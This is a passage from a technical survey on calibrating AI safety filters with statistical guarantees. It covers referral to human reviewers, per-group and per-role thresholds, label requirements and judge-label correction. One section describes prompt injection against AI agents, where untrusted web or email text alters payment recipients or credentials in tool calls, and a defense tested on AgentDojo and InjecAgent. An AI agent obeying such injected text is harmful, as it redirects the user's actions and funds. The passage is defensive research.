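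Each of the 30 runs used a new draw of 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. In the table, excess severity is how much worse, on average, the chosen reply was than the less severe one.

| System | Excess severity | Chose the more helpful reply | Sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| Budget of 0.60 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 19% |
| Budget of 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 72% |
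| Budget of 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% |

Excess severity stayed within every budget, but the gain in helpfulness was modest. With a budget of 0.30, the system chose the more helpful reply 3.7 percentage points more often than a comparable system that consulted the Guardian at random. With a budget of 0.10, it sent nearly everything to the Guardian and chose the more helpful reply about a third more often than the Guardian alone. The paper's text describes this as more than double the Guardian's rate, which doesn't match its own figures.

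The loss compares the system only with what the Guardian would have chosen, so the guarantee doesn't directly limit harm. Choosing the less dangerous of two dangerous replies adds no loss, and neither does a Guardian error that scores a harmful reply as safe. A useless Guardian that gave every reply the same score would produce zero loss at any gap, so CRC would let the Primary decide everything.

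The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, show the same limitation. A budget of 0.10 here means that accuracy should fall no more than ten points below the Guardian's. The Guardian was right 83.3% of the time and the combined system 76.6%, so the system met its budget while getting nearly a quarter of the questions wrong. To limit the actual error rate, a deployer needs labels that don't depend on the Guardian and a loss that includes the Guardian's mistakes.

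In the safety experiment, the guarantee and the reported results are also in different units. The Guardian scores the less severe reply 1 and the other 0, so the loss as defined is the share of prompts on which the system picks the worse reply. The results are in severity points, where one bad choice can count for up to 3 points.

### Predicting which decisions are wrong

Referral can also be based on a separate model's estimate of whether the filter's verdict is correct, rather than on the filter's own score. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to make this estimate from only the text and the verdict. They designed the method for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' messages. Such a service can't label its own traffic, so the correctness model has to learn from other data.

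Faulkner and colleagues tested this with 13 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts, each time training on 12 and testing on the one left out. The three filters were right on only 58% to 69% of items, averaged across the datasets. They then ranked each filter's verdicts by estimated chance of being correct and measured the error rate among the top-ranked ones.

With its best ranking, Qwen3Guard could decide about 36% of cases automatically at a 10% error rate, and 60% at a 20% error rate. Across the three filters, the best rankings allowed between 24% and 36% of cases to be decided automatically at a 10% error rate. The ranking is clearly useful, since accepting every verdict would have meant an error rate of roughly a third or more. But to keep the error rate of Qwen3Guard's automatic decisions to 10% or less, an operator would have to refer almost two-thirds of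 its traffic to reviewers. If the reviewers erred on 5% of those referrals, the whole system would have an error rate of 6.8%.

These figures are measurements on the test data, not certified limits. Faulkner and colleagues pooled the test data from all 13 datasets to draw the curves, so the results depend on that mixture. An operator would still need labelled examples to find the right cut-off for its own traffic. It couldn't simply accept verdicts with an estimated 90% chance of being correct, because those estimates were off by at least 20 percentage points on average. Strict privacy rules would also require the reviewer to be an automated system. The method kept less than 2% of Qwen3Guard's decisions at 10% error when even automated systems had access only to scrambled fingerprints of the messages.

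### Looking safe by referring almost everything

A filter that decides only the easiest 2% of cases can have a very low selective error (the error rate on the cases it decides) and still be almost useless. A company could advertise that low error rate while its reviewers did nearly all the work. Stricter guarantees can make this worse, because a deployer often meets them by referring more cases to reviewers.

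Zwart's tests on Tox21, a benchmark for predicting whether molecules are toxic, show how large the effect can be. The model either decided a case by giving one label or deferred by leaving both open. The target was to include the correct label at least 90% of the time. Standard conformal prediction decided 52% of cases but missed the target in 30.5% of trials. A correction for small calibration sets lowered the misses to 6.8% of trials and the share of cases decided to 40%. A more conservative correction lowered the misses to 0.5% and the share decided to 22%.

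Meeting the 90% target also doesn't guarantee an error rate below 10% among the decided cases. On one of the 12 toxicity tests, the model decided 76.8% of cases and was wrong on 8.1% of all cases, so its error rate among decided cases (selective error) was 10.5%. The overall error rate was lower because deferred cases keep both labels and therefore never count as errors.

Zwart recommends measuring these rates on a second labelled sample, called an audit set, after fixing the thresholds. The publisher would count harmful and harmless comments separately among those the filter passes, blocks and refers. Those six counts give the automated share, selective error, the share of wrongful removals and the number of harmful comments that reach reviewers.

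The publisher can also use the audit to plan staffing. If the filter refers 160 of 2,000 audited comments, the publisher can expect roughly 670 to 930 referrals from the next 10,000, with 95% confidence, if the traffic stays the same. Pham and colleagues' tests of UniGuard showed that an automated share measured on one kind of traffic may not hold for another.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluate the filter and the reviewers together in *READY or Not*. In their clinical audit, an AI agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states its confidence. Audits with low confidence go to a clinician. For each of 16 AI systems, they used 375 cases to choose the confidence threshold that needed the least review, then tested it unchanged on another 375. A system qualified if the 95% lower confidence bound on the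 combined accuracy of agent and clinician was at least 76%.

On the first 375 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without review and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review to qualify, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, whose confidence better predicted its mistakes. The size of this gap depends on the target, because each system gives only a limited number of confidence levels, which limits how finely its threshold can be set.

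Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five different confidence levels and met the target only by sending every case to review. Chatrath and colleagues rightly mark this as qualifying without deployment, since the system looks safe only because people do all its work. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review. Its measured accuracy was 76.2%, but the lower bound on its accuracy was 72.5%, so it failed.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the clinicians reviewing cases would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received, and measured no actual reviews. They also report the minimum reviewer accuracy each system would need to qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A hospital could compare these figures with its own clinicians' accuracy on referred cases before choosing a system. It would probably also want a target higher than 76%, which allows nearly one audit in four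 to be wrong.

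## Separate guarantees for categories, groups and types of action

The guarantees so far limit an error rate over all of a deployment's traffic or all of its harmful items. That overall rate can stay within its limit even when the filter fails badly on one kind of item. At its original threshold of 0.12, the homework helper's filter missed 49 of 999 harmful calibration messages. Suppose a topic classifier runs before the filter and sorts those messages as follows.

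| Topic | Harmful messages | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 599 | 12 | 2.0% |
| Violence | 299 | 10 | 3.3% |
| Self-harm | 101 | 27 | 26.7% |
| Total | 999 | 49 | 4.9% |

The total is within the 5% budget, but the filter misses more than a quarter of the self-harm messages.

An overall limit on the error rate allows a much higher rate in a small category. If a category makes up a share p of the items and has an error rate r, it adds p × r to the overall rate. The other categories can't add less than zero, so an overall limit of α guarantees only that r is at most α/p. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that r reaches this limit when all the errors fall in one category. With an overall limit of 1%, a category that makes up 12% of items can have an error rate as high as 1%/12%, or about 8%. Self-harm makes up 10% of the homework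 helper's harmful messages, so a 5% limit allows the filter to miss about half of the self-harm messages. The filter could miss every message in a category with a share of 5% or less.

An operator who sees only overall error rates would have to shrink the budget to α × p to protect such a category. For self-harm, that means an overall miss rate of about 0.5%. Rahman and colleagues prove this by constructing two deployments with the same scores and overall errors, where the errors fall in the rare category in only one of them. A method that uses only the overall figures treats both the same, so it has to be strict enough for the worse one.

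Real filters can perform very differently across categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that the larger Llama Guard 3 averages an F1 of 0.56 across seven categories, ranging from 0.38 to 0.78. Every model in the comparison did poorly on the same three categories, which the paper attributes to how it defined them.

### A threshold for each group

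The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which is called the Mondrian method in conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* defines it for groups based on an item's features, its label or both.

1. Before looking at the calibration results, define the groups and give each a risk budget.
2. Split the calibration set by group.
3. Pool any groups that are too small for their budgets.
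4. Run CRC separately on each remaining group or pool.
5. In use, identify each item's group and apply that group's threshold.

With a 5% budget for every topic, the homework helper may miss 29 of the 599 sexual messages, 14 of the 299 violent ones and 4 of the 101 about self-harm. The self-harm threshold might fall from 0.12 to 0.04, while the other two rise. The filter would wrongly block fewer questions about historical wars but more messages about sadness, including some from children asking for help. The operator should therefore measure false alarms by topic too.

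*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that the usual guarantee holds within each group. If all the examples are exchangeable, so are those within a group, and the proof of CRC applies to them unchanged. When the groups don't overlap and all have the same budget, the overall rate also stays within that budget even if the mix of groups changes, provided the traffic within each group stays the same.

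An operator who wants high confidence in all K groups at once, instead of CRC's average guarantee, can apply the exact binomial bound to each group with a failure probability of δ/K.

Groups can also overlap, as when a message is about self-harm and written in Spanish. Aldirawi and Guo show that each group's limit still holds if the system is at least as cautious as that group's calibration requires. For a limit on misses, the filter can apply the lowest threshold of any group the message belongs to. It could also apply the lowest threshold of all the groups, here 0.04, to every message, which would meet all the miss budgets without identifying each message's group during deployment. Both options can block more harmless messages than necessary.

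### Groups too small to certify

Even if the filter misses none of a group's n calibration examples, CRC's calculation gives (0 + 1)/(n + 1), so the smallest budget it can certify is 1/(n + 1). That minimum is just under 1% with 101 self-harm messages and 10% with nine. For any budget below the minimum, CRC would block every message in the group.

Aldirawi and Guo prove that no deterministic rule can avoid this limit using the group's data alone. Suppose that, given n calibration examples that every threshold would catch, a rule chooses a threshold short of blocking everything. Take n such examples, add one harmful message that scores just below the chosen threshold, and shuffle them. The low-scoring message comes last with probability 1/(n + 1). When it does, the other n examples are the calibration data, so the rule chooses that same threshold and the filter lets the message through. If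 1/(n + 1) is larger than α, this violates the guarantee, so the rule must block everything even when every threshold would catch all n calibration examples.

Overcoming this limit requires information from outside the group. Pooling small groups provides this, but the certificate then covers only the pool's average, and the α/p problem recurs within the pool. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) addresses settings with many classes and few labels for each.

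*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) keeps small groups separate but moves their thresholds toward the overall one, with a larger shift for smaller groups. If the homework helper gave equal weight to the self-harm group's own threshold of 0.04 and the overall threshold of 0.12, it would use 0.08 for that group. This makes thresholds for small groups less erratic, but it gives up the group's guarantee. The filter would pass self-harm messages scoring between 0.04 and 0.08, which the group's own threshold would block.

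### Roles in an agent's tool calls

When an AI agent makes a payment, its tool call contains several fields, such as the account, the amount and a note. A web page or email the agent has read may reasonably influence the note but should not change the account. CORA, the phone-agent system that Feng and colleagues tested, gives the whole action one score. Rahman and colleagues instead score each field and calibrate a separate threshold for each role a field can play, including target (such as a recipient or account), credential, command and content.

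A field scores high if it resembles untrusted text more than the user's request. The system restores a high-scoring field to a trusted value if there is one, and otherwise rejects or refers the call. The loss is 1 when untrusted text has changed a field against the user's intent and the system lets the change through.

Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two benchmarks that expose agents to hostile text. One of them, AgentDojo, covers banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, limiting the average violation rate over all fields to 10% let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, while the role-based method let through none. With GPT-4o-mini on InjecAgent, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, although every attacked target field got through.

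These comparisons favor the role-based method, because its limits on target violations were 1% or 2% in the main tests. However, four kinds of single threshold aimed at a 1% limit each exceeded it on at least one model, with violation rates of up to 21%, while the role-based method stayed between 0% and 0.3%.

The protection was expensive. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged fields are restored | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
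|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| CRC on the overall average | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| CRC for each role | 0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Because the runs were recordings, these figures don't show whether an agent would find another way to finish its task after a block.

In tests that applied thresholds unchanged to eight new combinations of attacks and models, separating the roles mattered more than CRC's conformal correction. Fixed thresholds for each role met a 2% target limit every time, with or without CRC, while a single CRC threshold met it 57.5% of the time. But the separation depends on correct role labels. When Rahman and colleagues scrambled 30% of the labels, target violations rose to 4.5%.

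Credential fields were too rare to certify on their own. Each calibration split had between 0 and 22 of them, so the smallest certifiable budget ranged from an average of 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% certificate possible, and observed no credential violations. But credentials made up only about 3% of GPT-4o's pool, so a 1% limit on the pool would allow violations in about a third of its credential fields. The paper rightly describes credentials as controlled in the tests rather than certified.

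Some of the results, including the comparison with four single thresholds, use a diagnostic score that no real system could compute. It measures how closely a field matches the attacker's text, and that same match determines whether the field counts as a violation. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.71 for the deployable score used in the table above. With either score, average target violations were 0.3% or less under a 2% budget. In a harder test, where a score based on text overlap ranked fields worse than chance, recalibration still kept violations below 0.1%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

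The certified rate is calculated over all target fields, including those nobody attacked, so it falls when attacks are rare, as does a miss rate measured over all traffic. In these tests, 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked. A deployer that expects fewer attacks should calibrate only on attacked fields.

### What finer groups cost

Each extra group divides the calibration data further and adds another test that must pass. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured the effect on selective prediction in four domains. They required at least 90% of automatic decisions to be correct in every certified group and referred the cases they couldn't certify. The table shows the automated share for different numbers of groups. A dash marks a result they didn't report.

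| Groups | Tool calls | Content moderation | Skin lesions | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 97% | 52% | 32% |
| 2 | 17% | 95% | 49% | 27% |
| 3 | 14% | 91% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 | 9% | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | 85% | 58% | 22% |
| 7 | – | – | 46% | – |
| 8 | – | – | – | 27% |
| 13 | – | – | – | 17% |
| 18 | – | – | – | 4% |

Using the finest division instead of a single group cut the automated share in all four domains, for example from 97% to 85% in moderation and from 17% to 9% for tool calls. The share did not always fall steadily as the number of groups grew. Separate thresholds let a system decide more cases in its easy groups, which can at first outweigh having less data for each group. With an 80% target, splitting recommendations into two groups raised the automated share from 65% to 79%, but with all 18 groups it was only 47%.

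The starting points differ mainly because some models were much closer to the target. The moderation classifier classified 89% of the comments in its test correctly, while the tool-calling model was right 83% of the time. For tool calls, the choice of target mattered more than the number of groups. Relaxing the target from 90% to 80% raised the automated share from 17% to 79% with one group and from 9% to 41% with four.

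The moderation figures cover only comments that the classifier predicted were toxic. These came from a collection in which Priye and colleagues had raised the share of toxic comments to 48%. The groups were predicted types of toxicity, but a block counted as correct if the comment was toxic in any way. A publisher could therefore use such a certificate to support a claim about wrongful removals, but not about toxic comments the classifier missed or whether removal notices gave the right reason. Priye and colleagues also used only one trained model in each domain, so another model could give quite different shares.

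### Falling back to a larger group

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree, with all traffic at the top, subjects below it, and levels of difficulty below those. Although the title refers to conformal risk control, the method uses exact binomial bounds and divides the failure probability equally among all the groups in the tree. It calibrates the smallest groups first, then each larger group on the cases that the smaller ones left undecided.

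The system first checks a question against the threshold for its smallest certified group. If the model's confidence meets that threshold, the system gives the model's answer. If not, the system tries each larger group up the tree, and refers the question if the model's confidence meets none of their thresholds. A hospital could do the same for questions about a drug, using thresholds for that drug, then its class of drugs, then all drugs.

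With the fallback, a hard question that fails the threshold for hard questions can still get an automatic answer under the overall threshold. The theorem limits only the average error among all the answers given at that overall level, so the error rate for hard questions can exceed the limit if easier questions bring the average down. An operator who needs a firm limit for each group should refer these questions instead of applying the overall threshold.

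Salem and colleagues tested three small language models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions with a 10% error limit. In one experiment, they calibrated thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level, without the tree, reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 11%.

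The 47% failure rate is less alarming than it sounds, because Qwen's average error was 9.9% and many of the breaches were probably small. The test was also biased against a confidence threshold, because it defined hard questions as those on which the model itself was least confident. When the test used another model's confidence to define difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

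On the original mix, the full tree reduced Qwen's error among answered questions from 7.0% to 1.8%, but the share of questions answered automatically fell from 85% to 48%. Much of the safety gain came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues checked this by tightening a single threshold until the model answered as many questions as it did with the tree. In five of six comparisons, the single threshold protected the worst-off difficulty level about as well as the tree. The tree's remaining advantage is that it finds a cautious setting automatically, whereas the single threshold in this check had to be set to match the tree's share of answered questions.

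### Which groups to merge

Merging two groups is reasonable when their errors do similar harm and nobody needs a separate figure for either. The publisher could merge two kinds of crude insult. The hospital could merge questions about two similar antibiotics, but it should keep questions about children's doses separate, because an error there could be much more dangerous.

Similar error rates are a weaker reason to merge groups than they seem, because estimates for small groups are noisy. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, the automated share averaged 25% when groups were pooled in order of estimated error rate and 28% when they were pooled in random order. The operator has to decide on any merger before seeing the certification data.

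Keeping meaningful categories separate can reduce automation. Priye and colleagues also tested classifiers that route requests to a voice assistant, with the requests divided into 18 areas. Forbidding mergers across areas lowered the share of requests handled automatically by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six areas had any automation. They still advise deployers to keep legally defined and fairness-sensitive groups separate, or to declare in advance which mergers are allowed.

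In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the filter Guard-3-8B flagged fewer than 10% of requests for misinformation in Igbo, compared with 30% to 50% or more in many other languages. A threshold calibrated on a pool dominated by those other languages could meet its miss budget while leaving Igbo speakers with little protection. Similarly, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that chat models often resisted attacks on prominent racial and religious groups better than attacks on disabled people.

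False alarms can be just as uneven. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five English dialects. One text filter wrongly blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English at a rate 28 percentage points higher than the comparison prompts. A similar amount of misspelling did not explain the gap. A publisher whose readers write in several dialects would need a separate limit on false alarms for each dialect.

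Before setting a separate threshold for each identity group, an operator should check why error rates differ between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the wording was the same across groups, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Calibrating reclaimed slurs as their own category would address that problem more directly than a separate threshold for every comment about Black people. However, differences in miss rates persisted when the wording was the same, so operators should still measure miss rates separately for each group.

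Applying different thresholds to different people may itself be unfair or unlawful. A shared threshold avoids this while still protecting each group. To limit misses, the operator calibrates a threshold for each group and applies the lowest one to everyone; to limit false alarms, it applies the highest. The operator then needs group labels only for the calibration data, but the least favorable group determines the threshold for everyone.

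If a protected group is too small to certify, pooling it with others would not produce the separate guarantee that the law or users require. The operator can collect more labels, or refer that group's cases and report that it has no certificate for them. Salem and colleagues warn that referral has its own drawback, because a group with more errors receives fewer automatic answers. Service can then be unequal even when error limits are equal, for example if Igbo speakers wait an hour for a reviewer while English speakers get an immediate reply.

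## How many labels a guarantee needs, and how to manage with few

A small group may have too few examples to certify, and so may a whole deployment, because harmful items are rare in most traffic. An operator can calculate in advance how many labels a guarantee will need. If the number is too high, the operator can use one of several methods that need fewer human labels, though each adds an assumption or gives up part of the guarantee.

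### The smallest sample that can pass

CRC can't certify a budget below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of relevant examples, so a 1% budget needs at least 99 of them. The relevant examples are harmful items for a limit on misses, harmless items for a limit on false alarms, and items the filter decides alone for a limit on selective error.

A high-confidence guarantee needs more. If the true error rate were exactly α, n independent examples would contain no errors with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The exact binomial bound can certify the budget only if this probability is at most δ, which means

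n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α at 1% and δ at 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the operator needs 299 examples with no error among them.

| Budget | CRC | Exact bound, 95% confidence | Exact bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, finding 299 harmful items by random sampling takes about 59,800 labels on average, or about 500 hours of reading at 30 seconds each. Half of all samples that size would contain fewer than 299 harmful items, and a 95% chance of finding enough takes about 66,000 labels. Certifying a 1% limit on false alarms takes far fewer labels, because about 301 random items will contain 299 harmless ones.

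The homework helper's operator can always reach zero misses on 299 harmful messages by setting the threshold at the lowest score among them. But a single odd message then determines how much harmless traffic the filter blocks. The expected miss rate is also only 1 in 300, a third of the budget. With 1,000 harmful messages, the exact bound allows four misses, so the operator can raise the threshold to the fifth-lowest score.

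### The chance that a certificate passes

An operator who wants to keep a particular threshold can't lower it to rule out errors, so whether the threshold passes certification depends partly on chance. The probability that it passes is called certificate availability. Priye and colleagues calculate this probability in two steps. Let n be the number of calibration cases the system decides automatically, r its true selective error, and γ the failure probability allowed for one test.

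1. Find e*, the largest number of errors that still passes. This is the largest e for which P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ e) ≤ γ.
2. The availability is P(Binomial(n, r) ≤ e*).

Suppose the system must be right in at least 90% of its automatic decisions, and the guarantee may fail with a probability of 5%. With 179 automated cases, the system passes if it makes at most 11 errors. If its true error rate is 5%, it has an 81% chance of passing.

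With several groups, γ is δ divided by the number of groups. The table shows how many cases each group needs for 80% availability, with the same 90% target and a 5% overall failure probability.

| Groups | True error rate | Automated cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the cases per group by 2.5. Raising the error rate from 5% to 9% multiplies them by 30. A normal approximation explains the difference:

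n ≈ [(z₁√(α(1 − α)) + z₂√(r(1 − r))) / (α − r)]².

Here z₁ is the normal quantile for the failure probability and z₂ is the one for the desired availability. Adding groups affects the number of cases needed only by raising z₁, from 1.64 for one group to 3.09 for fifty. The margin between the budget and the true error rate, α − r, is squared in the denominator, so cutting it from five points to one multiplies the number of cases needed by about 25 if nothing else changes. By this formula, one group with a 9% error rate needs more than 5,000 cases.

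A system with a thin margin may therefore be easier to certify if it refers more cases. If a stricter confidence threshold halved the automated share but cut the error rate from 9% to 5%, each of the fifty groups would need 450 automated cases instead of 13,407. Even with the smaller automated share, the operator would label about 93% fewer cases in total.

If each of fifty groups has an availability of 80%, the chance that all fifty pass together is about 1 in 70,000, assuming the groups are independent. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 900 cases per group. The number of automated cases in a sample is also random, so a sample can contain too few. A 10% budget needs at least 29 error-free automated cases, and an operator who labels 58 items, expecting the system to decide half of them, has only a 55% chance of getting at least 29.

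The true error rate is unknown too, and planning from a rough estimate loses much of the benefit. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, a planner that knew the true rates chose groups that raised the automated share by 15.7 percentage points over groups of equal size in the data. With estimated rates, the same planner gained 0.5 points. Giving more of the failure probability to groups close to passing added another 1.1 points on average when the planner worked from a noisy sample. This requires no extra labels, as long as the operator fixes the split beforehand and the shares total no more than δ.

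### Adding a model's labels to a few human ones

Unlabelled traffic is plentiful, and a language model can label it cheaply. Prediction-powered inference uses the model's labels on a large sample and corrects them with a small human-labelled one. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply it to choosing thresholds. With L for the loss according to human labels and L̃ for the loss according to the model's labels, they estimate the risk at each threshold as

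(average of L̃ over N unlabelled items) + (average of L − L̃ over n labelled items).

The second term estimates the model's bias and cancels it, so the estimate is correct on average even if the model is inaccurate. Its variance is Var(L̃)/N + Var(L − L̃)/n, compared with Var(L)/n for human labels alone. The method therefore helps when the model and the humans rarely disagree.

Suppose the publisher wants to know what share of all comments are harmful and get through. A model labels 50,000 comments and puts this share at 0.9%. People label another 2,000 and find 24 such comments (1.2%). On the same 2,000, the model leaves out six of those 24 and wrongly includes two others, for a total of 20 (1.0%). The corrected estimate is 0.9% + 1.2% − 1.0% = 1.1%, which is about as precise as an estimate from 5,400 human labels.

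The publisher would have done better to ignore a less accurate model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance for the correction that simplifies to (d − b²)/n, where d is how often the model and the humans disagree and b is the model's net bias. In the example, d is 0.4%. A model that wrongly marked 3% of comments as misses would have a d of at least 3%, more than twice the variance of the human labels. When harm is rare, even a model that is right 97% of the time can therefore make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

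A guarantee needs a confidence bound as well as an estimate, and computing that bound can erase much of the gain from using a model's labels. For losses of 0 or 1, Einbinder and colleagues add together two exact binomial bounds, one on the error rate according to the model and one on the share of items where a real error occurred and the model missed it. The publisher might allow a failure probability of 0.5% for the first bound and 4.5% for the second. The combined bound is then 1.62%, barely better than the 1.68% from human labels alone. A normal approximation would give 1.34%, but its confidence level is exact only for large samples.

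In a test with 130 labelled ImageNet photographs, thresholds from the normal approximation broke the error limit in 18% of trials, when the allowed failure probability was 10%. Treating the model's labels as human labels also broke the limit. Among the valid methods, the sum of exact bounds worked best with few labels, but a betting bound on the combined estimate did better with larger samples. The same pattern appeared at 300 and 4,000 labels in a test on film reviews, where the aim was to stop reading early without losing accuracy.

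The method assumes that the labelled, unlabelled and future items are independent draws from the same traffic. It also needs enough human labels to measure the correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them, and sets a minimum of 15 labels for its own software. That minimum is for estimating an average, and a 1% safety budget needs far more labels.

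Limiting the miss rate to α takes an extra step, because nobody knows which unlabelled items are harmful. The operator can assign 1 − α to a missed harmful item, −α to a blocked harmful item and 0 to a harmless one. The average of these numbers is at most zero exactly when the miss rate is at most α, so the operator can use the same method to test whether the average is at most zero.

### Choosing which items to label

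The publisher can also save labels by concentrating them where errors are likely. Suppose it has 100,000 comments in the same proportions as the original table of 1,000, and wants to count the misses at a threshold of 0.5. It can skip the blocked comments, since none is a miss. It labels 40% of the comments that score between 0.2 and 0.5 and 8% of those below 0.2, about 10,100 in total. Each harmful comment found in the first group counts as 2.5, and each one in the second as 12.5, to account for the comments left unlabeled.

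The true number of misses is 1,000. The estimate is right on average and has a standard error of 67, compared with 94 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 18,000 labels to match that. The saving depends on harmful comments being more common above a score of 0.2 than below it. If they were equally common, reading more of the higher-scoring comments would only make the estimate noisier.

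In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) turn this idea into a high-confidence guarantee and name safety classifiers for language models as one use. For each incoming item, a policy sets the probability of asking for a label, and the method divides any observed loss by that probability. Because the weighted losses can take values other than 0 and 1, they use the betting argument for graded losses, with one imaginary gambler for each threshold.

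The policy can learn from earlier labels, but it must give every item a known minimum chance of selection. The lower this minimum, the smaller the bets must be and the more slowly evidence builds. The guarantee also holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can label in batches, check the result after each one and stop once the threshold is good enough. With an ordinary binomial bound, each check would give the threshold another chance to pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers similar protection for a calibration set that keeps growing.

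### Working from harmless examples alone

A new product may have no confirmed harmful messages. Its operator can still limit false alarms, since that calibration uses only harmless examples. If harm is rare enough, the operator can do this without labels, using only the scores and a trustworthy upper limit on the base rate of harm. The filter blocks at least (1 − π)f of all traffic, where π is the base rate and f is the false alarm rate. If it blocks 1% of traffic and at most 1% of traffic is harmful, the false alarm rate can't exceed 1.01%. In the publisher's comments, where 5% are harmful, a filter that blocked only 1% would miss at least 80% of the harmful comments.

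The filter itself can also learn from harmless data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) group harmless prompts by the internal features they activate in a language model. In the simpler of two versions, a new prompt scores high if it lies far from the nearest group. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the two versions had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, while a simple detector trained on both safe and unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. The gap was much wider on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the two versions reached at most 0.79 and the simple detector reached 0.98.

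Calibrating a threshold on harmless prompts can guarantee a 5% false alarm rate for a detector that flags unusual prompts, but it can't guarantee a miss rate. Unusual prompts are often harmless, and a polite request for help hiding missing opioids could look like ordinary hospital traffic. Measuring the miss rate requires harmful examples, and the average rate on past attacks may not hold for future ones.

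### Thresholds that vary from sample to sample

With few labels, two operators who calibrate the same filter on the same kind of traffic may get quite different thresholds. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, try to reduce this variation by resampling. They divide the calibration set into G equal batches, draw several examples with replacement from each batch, and average their losses. They then run CRC, treating each batch's average as the loss of one example. A second version gives the examples in each batch random weights instead of resampling them.

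Random weights gave the least variable thresholds on answers to ambiguous questions, and resampling improved moderately on ordinary CRC. According to the paper's formula, random weights add noise to each batch's average, so the benefit probably comes from breaking up ties rather than lower variance. The average-risk guarantee still holds if the batches are independent and drawn from the same distribution.

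Neither version reduces the number of labels needed. With n examples in G batches, the correction for the next example rises from 1/(n + 1) to 1/(G + 1), so a 1% budget requires at least 99 batches. With 1,000 examples in 50 batches and a 5% budget, the average calibration loss can be at most 3.1%, compared with 4.9% under ordinary CRC. An operator with very few harmful examples can't spare the budget that this larger correction uses up.

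### Certificates built on a judge's labels

Many teams use a language model as a judge and treat its verdicts as the truth. Suppose the publisher wants to certify that at most 20% of its removals are wrong, and has a judge review 2,000 of them, of which 25% are actually wrong. The judge catches only 60% of the wrong removals, because it and the filter tend to misclassify the same innocent comments as offensive, and it labels 4% of the justified removals as wrong. It marks 300 + 60 = 360 removals as wrong, or 18%. The exact 95% upper bound is 19.5%, so the publisher certifies the 20% limit even though the true rate is 25%. Having the judge review more removals would not correct this, because the bound would only move closer to 18%.

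A human-labelled subset exposes the error. People check a random 200 of the removals and find 50 wrong ones and 150 justified ones. The judge had marked 30 of the 50 and six of the 150. With t for the share of real errors the judge catches (60%) and u for the share of correct decisions it marks as errors (4%), the judged rate is u + (t − u)r, where r is the true rate. Solving for r gives

r = (judged rate − u) / (t − u) = (18% − 4%) / (60% − 4%) = 25%.

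Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in t and u. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. An interval narrower than ten percentage points then requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judged answers.

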